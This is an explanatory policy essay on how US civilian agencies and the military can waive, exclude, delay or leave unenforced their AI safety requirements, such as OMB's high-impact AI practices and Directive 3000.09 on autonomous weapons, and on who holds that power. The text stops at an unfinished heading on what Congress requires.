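# Who Should Decide When AI Safety Requirements Yield to Urgent Mission Needs

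## What does it mean to exempt an AI system from a safety requirement?

Governments use artificial intelligence to identify travelers at borders, help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and search visa applicants' records. Some governments have written safety rules for these systems that allow exemptions for emergencies, military operations, and other work that officials consider too important to delay. An exemption is any decision or provision that frees a particular activity from a rule that would otherwise apply to it. The operational reason for an exemption, such as an approaching storm, is usually called mission need.

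Someone then has to judge whether the need outweighs the rule. The deploying agency, the government body that wants to use the system for its own work, knows that work best, but it would be excusing itself. An independent body does not run the mission, and the agency cannot direct or dismiss its members, but it may know less and take longer. A court could also decide. People arguing over AI exemptions mostly debate which of these should hold the power, and they can miss that safety rules often give way without anyone deciding that they should.

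### What the rules require

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out the central list of duties for American civilian agencies. The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deploying it. If the agency cannot see the vendor's code or data, it must test in some other way, for instance by querying the system and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its data and its likely effects on the public. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development comments on the assessment, and a named person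 signs to accept the risk.

Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm, train its operators, maintain human oversight suited to the use, and offer the people affected a human review or an appeal where appropriate. If the system does not meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it.

The consequences of an exemption depend on which duty it removes. An agency that skips testing does not know how often its system fails or in what kinds of cases. If it tests but does not monitor, it knows the failure rate only for the conditions it tested. If it offers no way to appeal, a person the system has wronged may have nobody to complain to, however good the testing was.

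A hypothetical disaster agency has a new AI system that assigns rescue teams during a hurricane. The system uses emergency calls, flood readings and drone pictures to work out which team should go to which street. A hurricane is four days from land, but the agency needs 100 more days to finish the required testing. The American rules would initially treat the system as high-impact, because the OMB memorandum includes the safety-critical functions of emergency services in its list of presumed high-impact uses.

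### Four ways a rule can yield

The agency could seek a waiver, an exemption that an official with power to set the rule aside grants case by case. Under OMB's memorandum that official is the agency's own chief AI officer, who must give written reasons specific to the system. Waivers are an old device, and the case for them is not hard to see. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, defends them on the ground that general rules sometimes fit a situation badly and that an emergency can make compliance impossible. ACUS advised agencies to announce how long each waiver lasts, to publish written explanations where they can, and to consider taking public comment before approving one. (ACUS keeps the word "waiver" for powers that Congress has granted expressly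 and uses "exemption" where the power is only implied. The usage here is looser.)

ACUS had in mind an agency that excuses someone else from a requirement. Its example for emergencies is the Stafford Act, the federal disaster-relief law, which lets state or local authorities in a major disaster ask a federal agency to relax the administrative conditions on its aid. Under OMB's memorandum, the disaster agency would instead decide its own request for an exemption.

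An exclusion is a limit written into the rule, so the rule never applies to some activity and nobody has to decide whether to exempt it. OMB's memorandum, for example, does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and no official has to sign anything to exclude it. Definitions can have the same effect. The disaster agency might argue that because a human dispatcher makes the final decision, the system's output is not a "principal basis" for it and the system is not high-impact. Under OMB's rules, human oversight does not settle whether a system is high-impact, but an agency official may still conclude that a presumed high-impact use falls outside the definition if the official documents that conclusion for the chief AI officer.

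Agencies often determine that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active high-impact uses in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, and another 46 that the department had presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not, usually because the tool only supports a decision. Alder's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that the federal personnel office took a similar position in August 2026. It advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, although hiring and pre-employment screening are both on the list of presumed high-impact uses. These readings may well be right for particular tools, since a search function that tidies up addresses differs from one that ranks suspects. But the label decides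 whether any of the duties apply, and Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) found that agencies apply it inconsistently and that their public descriptions are seldom longer than a paragraph.

Pilot programs can also be exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license-plate tool back to "pilot" status in July 2026 without giving a reason, though the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also removed the tool's safeguard entries from Homeland Security's AI inventory.

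Delaying a rule's start date postpones its duties without changing them. The European Union did this in 2026 with its AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems by level of risk. The National Law Review reported that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect six days before those duties would have begun. For the additional 16 months, nobody who runs such a system needs an exemption from them, whether the system is nearly compliant or dangerous. The disaster agency would likewise need no exemption during hurricane season if the testing rule started afterward.

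Finally, the agency could start using the system without finishing any more tests and wait to see whether anyone objects. This kind of non-enforcement needs no provision in the rules. OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact systems or stop using those systems. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline, and a few appeared to have missed it entirely. Homeland Security had not posted an update, and its officers were still using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that matches people's faces against government records. In January, the department's inventory had shown that ICE had no fail-safe, appeal process or finished impact assessment for the app. The department published its update in July. The safeguards may have been in place by April but unreported. If they were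 not, the requirement went unenforced for about three months without anyone signing an exemption.

Actual waivers are rare. In April, FedScoop found only one in use, at the Energy Department, where the chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Many systems changed category or status in the same months, so it seems at least as likely that agencies had easier ways to get relief from the rules as that few needed it.

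Exclusions, delays and non-enforcement are easier than waivers because the usual checks apply to specific decisions. Written reasons, a report to an overseer, an expiry date and court review all depend on an identifiable official setting aside a particular rule for a particular system on a particular day, as happens with a waiver. The drafters of an exclusion make the choice earlier and in general terms, and a delay covers every system at once. Lawmakers may have debated either one in public, which is a real check, but nobody examines the individual system when it goes into use. Non-enforcement is an omission and may leave no document. Reclassification falls somewhere between a waiver and an exclusion. An official does decide, and OMB requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each determination, but the official formally decides only what the system is and never has to argue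 that the mission outweighs the risk. Homeland Security gave a justification for downgrading one visa database but not for downgrading a border-identity tool.

### Who grants, by what test, and who can undo it

Even where there is a proper waiver, people tend to conflate who grants the exemption, what test that person must apply, and who can undo it afterwards. The dispute over Homeland Security's latest AI directive involves all three. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reported that the directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the privacy and civil rights offices have no independent review, that neither Congress nor the public gets notice, and that the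 waivers have no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected to the test. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, and she thinks any capable officer could write a justification that meets that standard. An outside reviewer would partly address Bowman's complaint, which concerns who grants the waiver and who can undo it, but not Levinson-Waldman's, because the reviewer would apply the same loose test.

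Waiver tests differ in what an agency must show, as well as in how strict they are. OMB accepts two grounds for a waiver. The first is that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall. The disaster agency would have to argue that more people will die under manual dispatch than under a half-tested system, and an outside engineer could at least examine that claim. The second is that the requirement would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Here the agency is judging the importance of its own work, and it is much harder to see what evidence would prove that judgment wrong.

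The power to undo a waiver may belong to the official who granted it, a superior, an outside body or a court, or the waiver may expire on a fixed date. Under OMB's memorandum, the chief AI officer who grants a waiver also certifies each year that it is still valid and may revoke it at any time.

### Law, policy and the timing of approval

How firmly a rule binds depends partly on where it comes from. An agency cannot waive a statutory requirement, which is set by an act of the legislature, unless the act allows it. A non-statutory requirement rests on policy, so the executive can waive or change it. OMB's minimum practices are mostly non-statutory. Congress required OMB to issue a memorandum on the subject, but OMB worked out the practices. The 2025 memorandum replaced one that the previous administration had issued only a year earlier. It kept many of the old safeguards, but OMB could have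 replaced them without a vote in Congress, whereas the EU needed an amending regulation to move a date.

The source of a rule also affects who can challenge a violation. OMB states in a footnote that its memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public. If the rescue system sent no team to a family, the family could hardly sue on the ground that OMB had told the agency to test the system first.

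Approval can come before or after the exempted use begins. The American military uses prior approval for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. To allow for urgency, it excludes from senior review operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vessels against sudden or massed attacks and engage only equipment targets such as incoming missiles, presumably because that defense can't wait for officials to meet. With after-the-fact approval, the disaster agency would start using its system at once, apply for permission within a fixed time (say two days), and switch the system off if permission was denied.

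A court can play two different roles in an exemption. It can make the decision itself, as a judge does when police apply for a search warrant. Or it can carry out judicial review, examining only whether an official's decision was lawful, meaning that the official had the power to make it, applied the right test and gave coherent reasons. ACUS notes that agencies need legal authority for a waiver and must not grant one arbitrarily, and a reviewing court looks at points like these. The court may also show deference, which means giving weight to the official's judgment instead of forming its own. A judge could therefore uphold the disaster agency's waiver while thinking it unwise.

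### A storm and a war

A military command might instead want to use a targeting aid, software that picks out likely targets in surveillance images, before anyone has tested it under realistic conditions. This request looks much like the disaster agency's, since both agencies have urgent work and don't want to wait for the tests.

The disaster agency knows more than anyone about the storm, its crews and how badly manual dispatch works when the phone lines fail. It does not know how its new system behaves in a real hurricane, which the 100 days of testing were meant to show. The command is in the same position, but much of what it knows is secret, so an outsider would struggle to check its account of the need. It may also know less about its tool than the agency does, because an adversary, unlike a storm, can try to fool the software. The Defense Department wants weapons with autonomous functions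 tested against adversaries who adapt.

In the hurricane, the system may help or harm the same population. An error sends a team to the wrong street, but leaving the system off may mean that a slower dispatcher reaches some people too late. These people can vote, complain to the press and call their representatives. The targeting aid may benefit the command's own troops by speeding up decisions, but a mistaken strike harms people who are often foreigners, have no say over the command, and may never learn that software was involved.

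The disaster agency needs an answer within four days. But hurricane season comes every year, and the agency would not be in this position if it had begun testing 100 days sooner or asked for a conditional ruling in the spring. Some urgency results from earlier choices, and a decider who looks only at the four days will not notice this. The command's deadline depends on the situation. During a surprise attack the command has minutes, but in the second year of a campaign it probably has time to finish the tests.

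Both organizations can turn their software off, but neither can undo a death caused by a mistake. The disaster agency can return to manual dispatch within the hour if it has kept the staff for it. It will also learn of many errors quickly, because people still waiting for rescue keep calling. The command may not learn for months, if ever, that it struck the wrong building, and until then it has little reason to stop using the aid.

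## Who can waive AI safety rules in US civilian agencies?

The chief AI officer of a US civilian agency can waive the minimum safety practices for high-impact AI without approval from anyone outside the agency. OMB gave these officers this power in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21. Other AI systems don't need a waiver because the minimum practices don't apply to them.

### Which systems the rules cover

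OMB's definition of high-impact AI covers significant effects on civil rights and privacy; access to education, housing, credit, jobs and similar programs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets, including classified information. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition in police work, decisions on benefits, and the movement of robots that could injure someone.

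An "appropriate agency official" can rebut this presumption, but OMB does not specify who qualifies. The chief AI officer may overrule that official's conclusion at any time and must send it to OMB only on request.

The minimum practices include testing, monitoring and a way for users and the public to give feedback, among other safeguards. The agency's impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the existing process, estimate the costs and set a schedule for reassessment. OMB encourages agencies to let someone accountable for the system's mission outcome accept the risk, so the person weighing the internal reviewer's doubts will often be the one who most needs the system to work.

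OMB relies on agencies to enforce the rules themselves and to stop using any system that does not comply. OMB can request the documentation, but an agency does not need outside certification before deploying a system.

### How a waiver works

Suppose the disaster agency, with the hurricane four days away, asks its chief AI officer to waive the unfinished testing. The officer cannot delegate the decision to a subordinate and must act "in coordination with other relevant officials", though OMB does not name them or give them a veto. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of this system in this setting, that testing would either increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. A general statement about the danger of hurricanes would not be enough. A waiver can cover a single practice, so the agency might skip the tests and still have to monitor the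 system, train its dispatchers and hear appeals.

The officer must report the waiver's scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days, which may be long after the storm ends. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons. An agency may lawfully leave some systems out of its public inventory, the yearly list of its AI uses. For those systems, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires the agency to publish how many have a waived practice and how many practices it waived for each. The officer keeps a central record and reassesses the waiver if conditions change significantly. OMB set no limit on how many times the officer may repeat the yearly certification.

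OMB therefore learns of a waiver after the officer has granted it, and the memorandum includes no step for OMB to approve or refuse it. As part of the White House, OMB could no doubt press an agency to revoke a waiver, but it would first have to notice the problem.

### Pilot programs

The same officer can exempt a pilot program from all the minimum practices at once, without meeting either of the grounds required for a waiver. The pilot must be small and short, but OMB sets no maximum number of users or months. The officer must track certified pilots centrally. People who may interact with the system should be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency should apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

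These conditions work for a trial of a chatbot that answers questions about park permits, since anyone who dislikes it can phone instead, but they suit the rescue system badly because a family on a roof cannot opt out of the dispatcher's software. Pilots also require less disclosure. Agencies must publish summaries of waivers and reclassifications but not of pilot certifications, and they have to answer the inventory's questions about safeguards only for high-impact systems that are fully deployed.

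### What changed from 2024

The Biden administration's version was OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. Its successor merged its two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into "high-impact". Both memoranda state the two grounds for a waiver in the same words and give the decision to the chief AI officer. The texts therefore do not support the claim in *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a comparison for the Federation of American Scientists, that the newer waiver standard is broader and more permissive.

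The larger change is in how agencies decide which systems the rules cover. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could decide that a system presumed to be covered was not. The officer needed a documented risk assessment, could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Waiving a rule required much the same procedure. Under the 2025 memorandum, a waiver still requires all of this, but a less senior official can exclude a system with a written notice.

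OMB also dropped its process for granting extensions. In 2024, an agency that could not comply in time could ask OMB for a nonrenewable extension of up to one year by submitting a justification, interim safeguards and a plan for compliance. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024) reported that OMB granted extensions for 206 uses, and that agencies cited reasons including trouble with independent evaluations and impact assessments. The 2025 memorandum gave all agencies a new year to comply but has no process for extending that deadline. Its general exemption for pilots is also new. The earlier memorandum encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, with strong monitoring and safeguards.

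Both memoranda make the chief AI officer responsible for promoting AI and managing its risks. In 2024 OMB asked officers to advocate for the benefits of AI inside the agency and in public. It also asked them to run a risk management program, conduct risk assessments where necessary, and help set up controls to keep the agency from using non-compliant AI. In 2025 OMB kept the duty to oversee compliance but put more weight on adoption, describing the officer as someone who will "champion" the agency's AI goals and asking agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". Each large agency also has an AI governance board, with the deputy head as chair and the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The 2025 memorandum dropped OMB's earlier suggestion that agencies consider giving a seat on the board to the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog.

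### What agencies have done

Agencies had to publish plans for following the memoranda, and some added steps to the waiver process. Under its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024), the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying and shared technology, sent waiver requests with a risk assessment to its AI Governance Board. Both the board and the chief AI officer had to approve, and GSA had issued no waivers at the time. By 2026, according to Langevin, requests went to the chief AI officer and a board of senior leaders that the officer co-chairs. Such a board makes it harder for one person to act alone, but its members all work for the agency that wants the waiver.

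Waiver policies vary among other agencies. Langevin found that the Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. did not expect to grant any waivers, and the small agency was still writing its procedure. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", the National Law Review reported. The Department of Transportation (2026) lets its offices request a waiver of its AI policy for a "compelling business reason". Requests must include an end date and milestones for reaching compliance, which OMB does not require. The department's AI officer must justify a refusal in writing but not an approval, though the wording is unclear and this rule may apply only to inventory entries. In any case, OMB's two grounds still apply to the minimum practices.

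The same is true of Homeland Security's directive, because waivers under it must be consistent with government-wide policy, but that condition does less to protect the department's own prohibitions. Wilkinson reported that the directive still bans improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, and that ICE awarded a $125 million contract in September 2026 for services that would allow monitoring of a million people. ICE told her it would check any AI in the contract against the directive. If the check found that the AI violated the ban, the chief AI officer could waive it.

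Agency inventories show how many systems waiver decisions could affect. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's file, counts 3,611 reported uses for 2025, and agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact. Government Executive (2026) gives the same total and places 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a high-impact share of 12 percent, compared with roughly 16 percent for the two older categories in 2024. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not, about one for every four that kept the label.

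AI Analytics also found that, for any given safeguard, agencies gave no answer for about seven in ten high-impact systems. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because agencies don't have to answer for systems that are not yet fully deployed. Of the 128 systems with an answer about appeals, 16 had an established process, 78 had one in development, and 34 were marked as not applicable. Agencies had to submit these inventories to OMB by December 2025, so the figures mostly show how much work remained before the April deadline.

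There are 445 high-impact systems and only one known waiver, at Los Alamos. FedScoop reported that the Energy Department had classed the Los Alamos tool as not high-impact, so the waived practice was not mandatory for it anyway. No government-wide total of waivers could be found. OMB's inventory form has no field for them, and each agency posts its own, so an agency may have posted a later waiver that no reporter has noticed.

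Agencies made other changes around the deadline. Veterans Affairs moved four deployed high-impact systems back to pre-deployment or retired them. This was appropriate because OMB wanted agencies to stop using systems that were not ready. The Energy Department relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system.

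Some agencies had not met every requirement. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that monitoring protocols were still in progress. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact system also had unmet requirements. FedScoop mentioned no waiver for either system. Part of the explanation may be that the 2025 memorandum makes no allowance for an agency that is merely late. Such an agency can stop using the system, or it can publicly declare that finishing the paperwork would unacceptably impede critical operations. That is a strong claim to make about an unfinished review, so agencies may find it easier to leave the requirement marked "in progress."

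### The objections and the reply

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told Federal News Network in 2024 that the criteria for avoiding the rules were highly subjective and might be too broad. He expected trouble especially in law enforcement, where agencies could describe most of their work as critical. OMB kept the same grounds in 2025, so his objection still applies. Toh would keep waivers, but he thought no emergency should excuse an agency from an impact assessment. An agency in a hurry could do a short one first and a fuller one later. This looks right for the disaster agency, which cannot fit 100 days of testing into four days but could spend an afternoon writing down how the system might fail and who would be hurt.

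Toh also complained that an agency could avoid the rules by defining its system as outside them, and later evidence supports this complaint more strongly than his other one. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who studied the 2025 inventory, told FedScoop that agencies often relied on the "principal basis" wording and that she found the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, pointed out that high-impact AI usually informs a human's decision, which makes it hard to tell whether its output is the principal basis for that decision. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

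The federal personnel office has given the best defense of the narrower reading. As Alder reported, the office reasoned in its August 2026 memo on hiring that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review is the justification for the decision. The office's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. The argument holds if the official actually does the review. But a manager with 300 applications and a ranked list from the software may read only the top ten, in which case the software has in effect rejected the other 290. An agency that has classed the tool as not high-impact has no duty under the minimum practices to monitor it and find out whether this happens.

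Critics can also object that the officer who grants waivers is charged with promoting AI. Under GSA's directive on AI use, the chief AI officer must promote AI across the agency and also chairs the bodies that check compliance. This officer has some reason to be careful, because a public failure would set adoption back. But a failure might happen years later or never become known, while the program office will complain about a delay right away.

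The officer must personally sign each waiver, publish the reasons, send OMB the evidence and reaffirm the waiver every year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a critic of how agencies classify systems, told FedScoop that waivers were worth watching because they could show how risk management was really going. Even a bad waiver therefore leaves a document that a reporter or a congressional committee can find.

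Publicity probably does restrain the use of waivers, and the count of one is consistent with that. But it can also push agencies toward relabeling and pilots, which expose them less. Late reporting weakens the restraint further. When FedScoop inquired in April, the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories. The yearly certification is also a modest check, because the officer who certifies that a waiver is still justified will often be the one who granted it.

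## Who can waive AI safety rules in the US military and intelligence agencies?

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. Since January 2026 the department has also provided for a board that can waive rules holding up its AI projects, except those written by Congress. It is unclear who can waive AI safety rules in the intelligence agencies, because President Trump rescinded the government-wide rules that covered them in June 2026 and no replacement appears to be public.

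OMB's memorandum has little bearing here, since it leaves out AI in national security systems. The military's rules are mostly its own, so it can also change them. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025, and some of its recent documents carry that name.)

### Which weapons need senior review

The main safety rule for weapons with autonomous functions is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The department must test both kinds under realistic conditions and design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It has never fixed what level is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense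 Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that describes the term as flexible, and adds that US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

Autonomous weapons require an additional step, called senior review. Suppose the command that wants a targeting aid also wants a drone that keeps hunting for enemy radar trucks after jamming cuts its link to the operator. Before formal development, the drone needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-ranking military officer. Before fielding, it needs approval again from the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman, this time along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

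At the first stage the officials mostly judge the design. They check that the drone will break off an attack, or ask an operator for input, if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second stage they look for results, including tests that account for enemy countermeasures, training that operators can use, and a completed legal review. Developers must also have shown that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves.

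The department defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use by any route, including prototyping, so a service cannot avoid the review by sending a drone to war as a prototype. But tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, and a trial near the front line could be hard to tell from operational use. Civilian agencies have more discretion, since a chief AI officer can exempt a small pilot that affects real people.

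Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised defenses of bases and crewed vessels, operator-supervised systems that protect deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels from enemy equipment, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The department added the exemption for systems that protect unmanned vehicles in 2023. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop a lethal version of the four-legged robot Spot, because a weapon that defends the robot against equipment no longer needs the review.

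The targeting aid probably doesn't need it either. Under the directive, a weapon that finds and ranks targets is semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which ones to engage. If the software is not part of a weapon system, neither the directive nor its testing requirements apply. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that this line is out of date and that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

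The military service or defense agency developing a weapon submits it for review, so it also makes the first judgment about whether a review is necessary. The department calls for written documentation when a weapon falls under one of the four exclusions, once before development and again before fielding. A working group drawn from offices across the department can advise, but only if asked. This resembles the reclassification of civilian systems, except that the military categories depend partly on physical facts. Whether a weapon attacks people or equipment is easier to check than whether software is the "principal basis" for a decision. The "operator-supervised" category is harder to check, because the operator must be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and one person watching fifty fast-moving interceptors may not be able to do that in practice.

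### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The department did not define that phrase or require the Deputy Secretary to give written reasons, set an end date, or send the weapon through review once the emergency is over.

The command cannot apply for a waiver itself. It has to persuade one of the four officials that it urgently needs the radar-hunting drone, which filters out some requests. But a waiver takes only two people, one to ask and one to grant it, while an approval takes the agreement of three. If the policy chief has doubts about the drone, the acquisition chief can ask for a waiver without the policy chief's agreement.

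A waiver lifts the senior review and its checklist, but other parts of the directive still require testing the weapon, training its operators and having lawyers examine it. Officials from outside the weapon's program use the review to verify that those things happened, so with a waiver, the service that wants the weapon would largely be checking its own work.

Little is public about how often these reviews and waivers happen. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Deputy Secretary has ever granted a waiver. A small number of waivers might mean that officials are careful about granting them, or only that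 the four exclusions leave few weapons to review.

### The Barrier Removal Board

The newer waiver power is broader and has fewer conditions. In an AI strategy memorandum dated January 9 (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force and ordered seven "pace-setting projects", one of them to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. He also told the department to eliminate "blockers", including testing and certification, as well as data sharing, contracting and hiring. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering was to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other blockers for immediate resolution.

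Some of these blockers should be removed. Before a military office can use new software, it needs a security approval called an authorization to operate, and Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's authorizations quickly. If one office has already examined a program properly, a second examination may add months of delay but little safety. Testing is different because a test of a targeting system produces new information.

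Hegseth named no members for the board and set no standard for its waivers. He did not require the board to record its reasons, report to anyone outside the department or give its waivers an end date. But he did require anyone who denies a data request from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to justify the denial to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering within seven days.

It is unclear whether the board can waive parts of Directive 3000.09. The directive is department policy, so its requirements are non-statutory, and Hegseth did not exempt it. On this reading, the board could waive even the testing duties, which the Deputy Secretary cannot waive. But the directive has its own waiver clause, which gives the decision to one named official for one stated reason, and a general grant of authority arguably should not silently replace that clause. If the board can waive the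 directive's requirements, Congress might not be notified when it does. The notification law described below covers waivers "under" Directive 3000.09, and the department's lawyers could argue that a board waiver is not one of these.

The board meets monthly, so it is poorly suited to an emergency in which a command has hours or days to act. Its purpose is to remove rules that constantly slow the department down. Because the need to remove such rules is permanent, a waiver granted to meet it has no natural end date.

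The officials who would exercise restraint are also responsible for deploying AI quickly. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board, receives monthly progress reports on the seven projects, and is one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The Deputy Secretary, who decides whether to waive the senior review, receives the same monthly reports. The directive requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to monitor AI in autonomous weapons and issue guidance on testing it. Hegseth told the office's head to act as a "Wartime CDAO" and to measure how fast the projects deploy their systems.

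### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that delay also harms people, since a drone that arrives a year late leaves them unprotected for that year. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system does not behave quite as its users intend. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force made the same point to DefenseScoop in October 2026, saying the task force would not accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast-moving threat.

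This is a serious argument, and the department accepted part of it in its 2023 directive, which states that minimizing failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. The government has also argued, in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. If that is true of a particular system, a long review delays a safety improvement.

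Slow testing also works poorly for software that changes quickly. Hegseth wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, so a year-long evaluation would certify a model the department had already replaced. He proposes that the department learn from using the models, with operators reporting back within days.

Learning from use works best when errors are easy to see and do little harm. Someone in the office will probably notice if a drafting assistant invents a regulation, but if a targeting system mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the command may record a successful strike. Operators can report only the errors they see, and realistic testing is partly a way to find the others before the system is used.

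The 30-day goal also conflicts with the directive. An approved weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment come to differ substantially from those approved. If the radar-hunting drone ran on a model that the department replaced every few weeks, three senior officials might have to reapprove the drone repeatedly. The department could treat most updates as insubstantial, keep new models out of weapons until it had tested them, or grant waivers routinely. Better simulation, which both the directive and one of Hegseth's projects call for, would ease the problem, but its results would be unreliable if its assumptions about what the enemy will do were wrong.

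### What changed in June 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It replaced NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI*, and rescinded the associated guidance, which had banned some uses of AI in national security systems and set minimum practices for other risky uses. The guidance had let an agency's chief AI officer waive those practices, much as OMB does for civilian agencies.

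Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, but his memorandum still calls for rigorous testing and evaluation and for systems that are reliable, steerable and controllable. It also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC described the commitment to constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

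The memorandum left the details, including any waivers of safety rules, to three later documents, all due within 90 days:

- a new version of Directive 3000.09, which the department must then review every year;
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, from the OMB director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body;
- a classified annex on sensitive issues.

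The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December 2026, neither the new directive nor the governance policy appears to be public. The government may have finished one or both without announcing it, and the annex would be secret anyway. The 2023 directive and its waiver for urgent military need presumably remain in force until a new directive takes effect.

For the intelligence agencies, Trump rescinded the old government-wide practices without waiting for the new ones. An analyst's AI tool that needed certain safeguards in May 2026 may not have needed them in July, without any official having to sign a waiver. Agencies still have their own internal policies and must follow the law, but there is no publicly known common rule for them to waive.

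Trump said the new policy should "maximize consistency" with OMB's civilian memorandum "to the extent appropriate". If its drafters copy OMB's waiver rules, each intelligence agency's own chief AI officer will decide whether to grant waivers, on the same two grounds as in civilian agencies. The requirement to publish a summary of each waiver would be the hardest to apply to secret programs. The drafters could also set stricter terms, as Trump did for a separate rule about suppliers, where he limited exceptions to one year and required agency heads to report each one to the White House.

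The new directive's definitions could also change who needs a waiver. If the department adopted the view of the think tank CSIS, targeting software would come under the weapons rules and perhaps under senior review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors updating the existing definitions over replacing them. If the department instead widened the four exclusions, it would need and report fewer waivers.

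### What Congress already requires

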